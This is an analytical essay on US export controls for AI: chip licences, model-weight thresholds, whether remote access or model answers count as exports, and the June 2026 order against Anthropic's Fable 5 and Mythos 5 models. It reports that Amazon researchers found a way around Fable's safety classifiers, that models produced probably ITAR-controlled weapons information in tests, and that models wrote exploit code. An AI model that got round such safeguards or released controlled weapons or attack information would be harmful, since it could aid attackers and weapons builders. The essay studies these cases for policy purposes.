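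Nvidia also didn't win by controlling what officials knew, as the computer industry had with its Itanium forecast, because anyone could look up the speed of an H200. So the remedy CNAS proposes for industry bias, more analysis by neutral experts, would have made little difference here. Sara McNaughton, a former BIS official who worked on the AI Diffusion Rule, accepts that companies bring a bias, as everyone does, and compares the policymaker to a judge who hears every side and then decides (McNaughton (2025), in *AI National Security Policy*). She also argues that rules have to be practical, because companies do the work of complying. The judge comparison is a good one, and it shows what was wrong with the phone calls, since a judge lets each side hear what the other says and doesn't take several private calls a day from one of them.

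Advisory committees come closer to this standard, since they include competing firms and announce their meetings. Licensing decisions are much more secret. The law keeps applications confidential to protect the applicants' business, and the H200 approvals became public only because Mast used a power that ECRA gives to Congress.

Chip shipments mostly stopped for other reasons. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, the company said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had lost his job as chief executive over reports of affairs, including one with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang has since returned to his job with Trump's help.

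The January rule still allows case-by-case licences. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to favour Chinese chips, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Teter told Congress that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on where the H200s that reached the mainland had ended up. Lutnick is due to explain the government's side to the Senate on 17 December.

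## Whether AI models and access to them can be controlled as exports

Officials can count H200 chips because someone has to ship each one. An AI model is a set of files, and most of its users never receive them. They send questions to a remote computer and read the answers. To decide whether the law requires a licence, a lawyer first has to work out what, if anything, has crossed a border. It might be the training algorithm, the training data, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the finished model), access to a model that stays on its developer's servers, or the model's answers.

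In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access as an export when it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Existing export rules fit access badly and model weights much better, but since November 2026 the American control list has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

### Three tests and two models

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, works from definitions that Wassenaar members share. A model can count as software or as technology, and so can the algorithm and data behind it. Wassenaar defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". Unless a list entry describes the software directly, three tests decide most cases:

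- Did the maker "specially design or modify" the software to develop, produce or use a listed item?
- Is the technology "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list? Under Wassenaar's definition, only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for that performance counts.
- Is it already public? Software in the public domain or on general retail sale is usually exempt, and so is basic scientific research.

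Suppose a Swedish company makes a gunsight that automatically finds and tracks targets. Such sights are on the Wassenaar munitions list. The company uses a published object-detection algorithm to train a model on 300,000 thermal images, which its staff have labelled by type of tank, gun and truck, and then loads the model into the sight.

The algorithm needs no licence. It is public, and shops use the same one to count customers, so it isn't "peculiarly responsible" for anything military. Unsorted thermal images would probably fail the "required" test too, but Brockmann argues that selecting and labelling data makes its purpose clearer. Here the labels let the sight tell one tank from another, so the data set probably is required technology. The weights are easier to classify as required, since the company made them only for a listed sight. Brockmann adds that many arms makers label their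 own data or commission it, which helps with export classification.

Suppose an American company trains a general chatbot on much of the public internet. It can write a cover letter, fix a program or explain how a tank's gun works. An army may find it very useful, but the company didn't design it for any listed item, and no listed item depends on it for performance. The chatbot is therefore neither "specially designed" nor "required", even if the company keeps the weights secret. Under American rules the weights would be EAR99, like Coastal's brushes, and the company could send them to most countries without a licence.

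Catch-all controls still apply, but they depend on what the exporter knows about the customer, and a chatbot company with millions of customers knows little about most of them.

If a defence contractor retrains the chatbot on its own labelled battlefield reports for use in a weapons system, the words "or modified" may also bring the new version under control, while the original stays uncontrolled. Countries differ in how strictly they interpret these terms, and exporters can't easily find out each country's interpretation. Brockmann wants governments to publish their interpretations and say which uses of AI worry them most, such as fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests new list entries for sensitive technologies like facial recognition. Publishing interpretations looks like the better option, because the United States has already tried a narrow list entry, with poor results.

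### Satellite pictures

The first American export control aimed specifically at AI was the January 2020 entry for satellite-image software. It covered only software with a graphical interface, and it had other gaps.

The export control entry named one kind of neural network, the deep convolutional network, then the standard design for images. Later that year, researchers at Google showed that a different design, the transformer, could match it. The entry also covered the tool that trains the network but not the trained network on its own, so a company could keep the tool in the country and sell the trained network abroad. A foreign customer who uploaded pictures to an American server received no software. Anyone could also download free tools that did most of the same work.

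BIS probably wrote the entry narrowly on purpose, since industry had objected to controls on computer vision as a whole. The narrow version bothered hardly anyone, but it's hard to imagine a foreign army it would have stopped. It is also outdated, because a user can now ask a general model in plain English to look for trucks in a photograph, without providing marked examples or training the model.

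### Weights above 10^26

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control based on a model's size, whatever its purpose. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) justifies the control on the grounds that more capable models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance.

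The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That much training would take 20,000 H100 chips about two months at their theoretical 16-bit speed, and perhaps twice as long in practice. The threshold was about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, the biggest open model of the time.

Sending the weights of a model above the threshold to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for all other countries. An exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries deploy their models anywhere not under an American arms embargo. So an American developer could run its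 model in its own data centre in India, but BIS would probably have refused a licence to send a copy to an Indian company. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology and set security conditions for storing them.

Showing weights to a foreign national in California could be a deemed export, which would have been a problem for companies with foreign employees. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the favoured countries. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, says the administration generally kept deemed-export rules out of its emerging-technology controls because of the effect on American business (ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*).

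Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt because published technology isn't subject to the EAR. BIS also saw little point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one anyone could download, so it exempted every closed model whose training took fewer operations than the most advanced open one. If somebody published an open model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to the same figure. BIS controlled a model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the leading open model's total, whichever was higher. In this example, the limit would be 10^26 operations.

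The rest of the rule dealt with chips. Close allies could buy them freely, and countries under an arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country got a quota, and BIS would presume approval within that quota. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other country. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

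As a measure of danger, the threshold of 10^26 operations had the same weakness as TPP. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which comes to at most 2 × 10^25 operations even if every chip ran at its theoretical 8-bit peak. V3 would therefore have been far below the threshold even if the company had kept it closed. A licence requirement also doesn't prevent theft, which is how a hostile government would most likely get closed weights, since the leading developers don't sell theirs. For that reason, the security conditions were perhaps the most useful part of the control.

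Companies complained mostly about the chip quotas and how quickly the rule was issued. Nvidia said officials had drafted it in secret, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, said the government was rushing it out days before a change of president without meaningful input from companies. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives 15 May as both the compliance date and the deadline for comments. BIS had a fair reason to keep the chip quotas quiet, because buyers could stockpile chips. It had much less reason to hurry over weights, because no developer was about to ship them abroad in bulk.

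Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department promised a replacement. The replacement came 18 months later, in the November 2026 chip rule. As Holland & Knight explain, only then did BIS formally remove entry 4E091 and its extension to weights trained abroad. The chip rule put no new control on weights in their place.

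When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for model weights, but the department could hardly have relied on it after telling its own staff not to enforce it. The entry also would not have addressed the department's concern, because it covered copies of a model and the department was worried about people using the model.

### Using a model without having it

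In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, so a provider didn't have to ask its customers' nationality and wasn't the exporter if a customer exported the results of a computation. But a provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help to make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to foreign IT staff at cloud companies, who might see customers' controlled data. Because the provider was not the exporter, it did not need a deemed-export licence for these staff. As of 2013, BIS was the only one of the main American export agencies that had given formal guidance on the cloud (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013).

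The opinion that best fits AI is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014). A company wanted to let foreign government agencies use restricted encryption software on its server without downloading it. BIS replied that the user sends data to the cloud and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country and no licence is needed. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating each customer as a possible export. The firm also stresses that BIS's advisory opinions answer particular questions about providers and were never general rules for the cloud.

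A hosted chatbot works this way. The user's prompt goes to a server, the model processes it there, and text comes back, while the weights stay on the server. BIS left one opening in 2014, when it wrote, without explanation, that "there may be export of technology" in such a case. BIS's page of *Advisory Opinions* published for general guidance lists these three cloud opinions and none about AI models.

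In 2016 BIS added a rule for companies that store controlled technology in the cloud. According to Latham & Watkins, sending the technology to a foreign server is not an export if the technology is unclassified, has approved end-to-end encryption, and isn't deliberately stored in a country under an American arms embargo. The export happens when somebody abroad gets the key. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt. But servers there would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the exemption would probably no longer apply.

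For foreign nationals inside the United States, the issue is instead what counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot releases neither technology nor source code. The user never sees the chatbot's weights, architecture or source code, and when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access isn't one.

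The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the replies. If distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, giving someone access may amount to handing over the technology, only more slowly. But according to the Harvard Law Review, the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out source code from it. The comparison is good, but it applies only to people inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For users abroad, the 2014 opinion is the stronger precedent.

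The essay also looks at sanctions law, which the Treasury has already used to bar some cloud services to Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and it has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The text of the export regulations seems to support treating access to a hosted model as a service. BIS can change its interpretation, but it has to explain why its old one was wrong.

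Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported before its November rule. The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed a version in September 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a new one in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. WilmerHale reported in mid-November that the new bill had not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

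The sponsors talk mainly about chips, but a closed model on a server in Virginia is also an item in the United States, so the bill would probably cover hosted models too. One Senate version mentions training models that could help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The bill would leave BIS to decide what to control and to write the rules afterwards. The sponsors' argument for the bill also casts doubt on the government's authority for the actions it has already taken without it. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate bill with Ron Wyden, said that when adversaries train models on American chips over a network, BIS "has no authority to require a license".

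### When the answer is the export

A chatbot's answers leave the server, and some may contain controlled information. If an engineer emails a foreigner a design for a missile guidance system, that is an export, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it makes no legal difference if a model wrote the design. Both the EAR and the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), define controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it.

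The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist who used to help the State Department decide what counts as a defence item. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled under ITAR in at least one category of arms. The testers are keeping the categories secret, and they didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the tests give little evidence of how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

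The exporter in such a case would most likely be the company that runs the model, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties don't require intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. This is in tension with the 2009 opinion, but a chatbot supplies content to its users, while a cloud provider that rents out processors contributes nothing to the content of what its customers compute. BIS's odd 2014 remark about technology may well apply here.

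The exemption for published information will often cover a model's answers, because models learn mostly from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private reply to one customer isn't a publication. The rules for an answer also depend on the reader's nationality and location. The same paragraph might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in Texas, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location, and classifying one technical document can take an expert hours.

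That leaves a company with three bad choices. It can classify every answer, which it can't do reliably; block whole fields of engineering, which would ruin the product for honest users; or ignore the problem and risk a penalty. Just Security recommends that the agencies set stricter expectations for the few most dangerous technologies and looser ones elsewhere, and take account of what foreign models can already do. This seems right, but it would require both officials and developers to know what the models can produce and which answers would worry a weapons designer, and at present each group knows only one of these.

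The danger is easier to manage among a developer's own staff, who may use stronger models with fewer safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already have written plans for foreign employees that cover logging, access, training and audits, and an AI company could adopt the same kind of plan.

The government would also have a better theory for controlling access if it focused on individual answers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a listed item. That would avoid the argument over "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. It would justify requiring a licence for particular subjects and customers, but not for the whole model, since most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with listed items.

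### Weights anyone can download

None of these theories helps control a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them, run them on their own computers and retrain them, and the developer can't take them back. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a chatbot for military work that they had built on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's terms forbade military use.

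How much this matters depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was comparable to an American model about six months older (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that the best American open model was about six months behind.

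The estimates rest on different tests, so the fall from eight months to three isn't a reliable trend. They also leave out models that companies haven't released. But they suggest that a licence requirement on closed weights now protects a lead of only a few months. That lead can still be useful, for example if a new model is good at finding software flaws and defenders get to use it first.

The United States could try to stop American developers from publishing model weights. BIS would have to exclude weights from its exemption for published technology, as it did with some encryption software, and the rule would then face a First Amendment challenge like the one in the Bernstein case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system. According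 to an article in Just Security, export controls would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open release in practice, and would do little about misuse at home.

They would also do nothing about Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models. Only China can restrict those models, and it has begun to consider doing so. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports from July that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of weights and training data abroad. An official proposal for new export controls followed in the autumn. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to cut off the supply but doesn't yet intend to use it.

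Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of models they publish, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Existing rules suggest several possible chokepoints. Anyone who wants to retrain a large open model or serve it to many people needs advanced chips, which BIS already controls. A version retrained for a weapon may meet the "specially designed or modified" test even though the original was free. US rules also prohibit Americans from helping with weapons of mass destruction, even if the information they use is public. These controls would hinder a state that wanted to run a model on a large scale much more than a small group that needed only a few good answers, which it could get with a few rented processors.

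### Copying by asking

Distillation, or training one model on another's replies, gets around controls on weights without anyone publishing or stealing them. The new model learns only what the questions drew out of the old one, but this is often much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They made the accusation in an advisory, which is a warning and doesn't require a licence for anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions in July.

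Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is neutral, since the official has a policy to justify and the developers have a reputation to protect. But the Chinese companies also publish much original research, so distillation probably does not explain most of the gain.

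Export law can do little to stop a rival from training its own model on an American model's replies. Nearly all of the replies concern ordinary subjects, so individually they contain no controlled technology, even if a rival can learn most of what the model can do from them together. If the Remote Access Security Act passes, BIS could require a licence for any use of American models by Chinese companies. Those companies could then open accounts under other names or buy access through a reseller in a third country, as some already do with chips. Only the developer sees the questions arrive. It can look for thousands of accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, but BIS would learn of those accounts only if the developer reported them.

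## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department restricted remote access to two AI models without waiting for Congress to give it that power. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and this is still the only test of whether doing so works.

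### Three days in public

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Fable is the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic first released Mythos in April, and by June officials were uneasy about who had it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company started with 12 American partners and added about 40 American software firms after consulting security agencies. It then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The Washington Post, which the article cites, reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50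 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut that company off when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports identified as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

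Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the date several times and that nobody had objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

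Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week and found a way around some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called officials that evening and the next morning.

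On Friday officials talked to Anthropic for hours. At about 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not take them down in that time. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline. Anthropic's other models kept running.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which BIS sends fairly often. The one Nvidia received in 2022 was mainly about sales to China, but Lutnick's covered "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened penalties for non-compliance (Business Standard). Inside the United States, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own engineers.

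He cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's 2018 review of emerging technologies came from the same part of the Act. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The law firm Mayer Brown points out in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that Lutnick didn't identify any product that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use, as the Act's definition of technology requires. The firm also thinks this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly refers to something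 else.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, fits the government's worry better. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the public evidence of these models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But section 744.22 concerns named countries, and Lutnick applied it to every country, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

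This mismatch is the main reason lawyers called the order unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) makes the same point about breadth, since earlier letters to chip suppliers dealt with particular buyers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers behind it weren't designed for a system that anyone can use over the internet. Whether such use is an export at all is a separate problem that affects both provisions.

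The wide scope has a practical justification, though Lutnick didn't give it in the letter. Anthropic already barred users in China, so a rule limited to the listed countries would have changed very little. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to use Fable would presumably have opened an account in a country not on the list. But with chips, BIS has usually responded to such workarounds by extending controls to particular countries and buyers.

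Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government than most. Writing before the letter became public, he found the order's likely legal basis at least plausible. His theory is that individual answers can be controlled technology, so he thought the department could defend blocking all foreign use as a precaution, in case Anthropic's safeguards let dangerous answers through. On this argument, the order's legality depends partly on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

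### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the fullest official account in a post on X. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Albergotti (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

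Other officials spoke anonymously. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning. Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*).

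Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It distinguished a narrow bypass, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of them. It said that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable after thousands of hours of testing by the company, the American and British governments, and outside firms. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

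In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down, and the company left it up until the letter arrived. The accounts differ on how serious the bypass was and how clearly officials explained the danger. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had warned the company that the government saw the export of Fable as a security threat. That may be true even if officials had spent hours arguing with Amodei about the bypass itself.

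By the end of June, Anthropic had tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. This account is a little less flattering than the one from 12 June, because it adds that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. It also says that every model Anthropic tried, down to the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

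Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but there is some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar control on intrusion software. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had got the kind of help that defenders need. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026)). Most of them presumably hadn't read Amazon's report, but they knew what the models do for people in their field.

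Officials may still have had reason to worry. Fable has Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so a tester who gets past one safeguard in the first week may not have found the worst the model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability that only Mythos has, but the government couldn't have known that on Thursday night, and the company making the claim was selling the model.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards a government could apply in a case like this. It could control only models that add substantially to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. He takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. This reason is weaker for a hosted model than for published weights because the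 developer can cut off access within hours, although users keep the answers they already have, including any attack code.

Officials seem to have applied the narrower standard. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. If so, the question is whether the bypass gave people anything close to Mythos-level help, and no official has publicly offered evidence that it did. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case on this point.

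The government's case was also hard to assess because new reasons for the order kept emerging. Sacks cited the bypass, while Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. One person told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the order. Each reason calls for a different remedy. A better classifier would fix the bypass, for example, but would do nothing about an intruder who already had access to Mythos.

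Some people suspected the Pentagon dispute was the real reason for the order. Sacks denied it, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which didn't help dispel the suspicion.

### Closing the gap

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. As Herrera and Nolan understand it, the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. According to press reports at the time, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around. No developer knows how to build those, and Anthropic had said when it released Fable that they were probably impossible, so the demand would have amounted to a permanent ban.

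Anthropic, the government and Amazon then reviewed the report and the evidence together, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the specific behaviour Amazon had found. This gave the negotiators something they could test. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker.

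The 99 percent figure applies only to Amazon's technique and doesn't measure how well Fable resists bypasses in general. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The company had already deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained.

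CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, published the day it announced its models' return. If it is accurate, it is awkward for Lutnick, because his department's specialists were praising safeguards he had treated as inadequate 18 days earlier. Both judgements could be reasonable, though, since strong safeguards can still have a hole.

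Lutnick eased the order in two steps:

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign destinations and foreign persons | Same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Still needed |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The letter of 26 June let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners", which he named in an annex. The exemption, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covers those partners' foreign employees. It works like the Entity List in reverse, because it names the organisations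 that don't need a licence.

Mythos, the less protected model, came back first, which makes sense if the government cares mainly about who the users are. But the exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees covered only Mythos, so for four days, on paper, they needed a licence to use the model with more safeguards but not the one with fewer.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, his reasons were that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. He did not say that the original concern had been mistaken. Fable became available to the public worldwide again on 1 July.

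It is hard to tell how much the classifier and Anthropic's promises each contributed to this. Both sides also badly wanted to settle. Rozenshtein noted in the first week that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

The government's influence over Mythos also seems to have outlasted the order. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had restored Mythos to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the rest, including foreign partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the same arrangement on 1 July, by which time no licence was required.

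### Speed and aim

The letter got the models shut down quickly. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, and less than five hours between the order and the shutdown. By comparison, BIS took three years to write a rule on renting AI chips. A hosted model is also much easier to control than a chip, because one company can turn it off everywhere and there is nothing to smuggle. But Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and Lutnick couldn't have ordered the Chinese company that makes it to shut it down.

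The government acted before it had checked whether existing models could do what Fable had done, which was the central question. Anthropic had run this test by Friday night, though it had an obvious interest in the result, and CAISI could have repeated it over a weekend. If the bypass was as grave as Sacks believed, waiting a weekend would have been a real risk, because Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has reported an attack that used the bypass in the three days Fable was available, so there is no way to know whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

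The letter was poorly targeted, because the concern was about what people might do with Fable, but a licence requirement of this kind depends on who they are and where they live. Under the letter, an American criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable, but a hospital's security team in Denmark could not. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the company might need some of them to fix the problem.

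Anthropic had a legal reason to shut everyone out, because the letter took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. At the maximum civil penalty, a thousand foreign users could have cost it about $374 million if each had counted as one violation, so few compliance officers would have advised it to guess who was foreign. Reddie suggests in passing that the shutdown may have served a political purpose for Anthropic, since it made the order look as drastic as possible, and this can't be ruled out.

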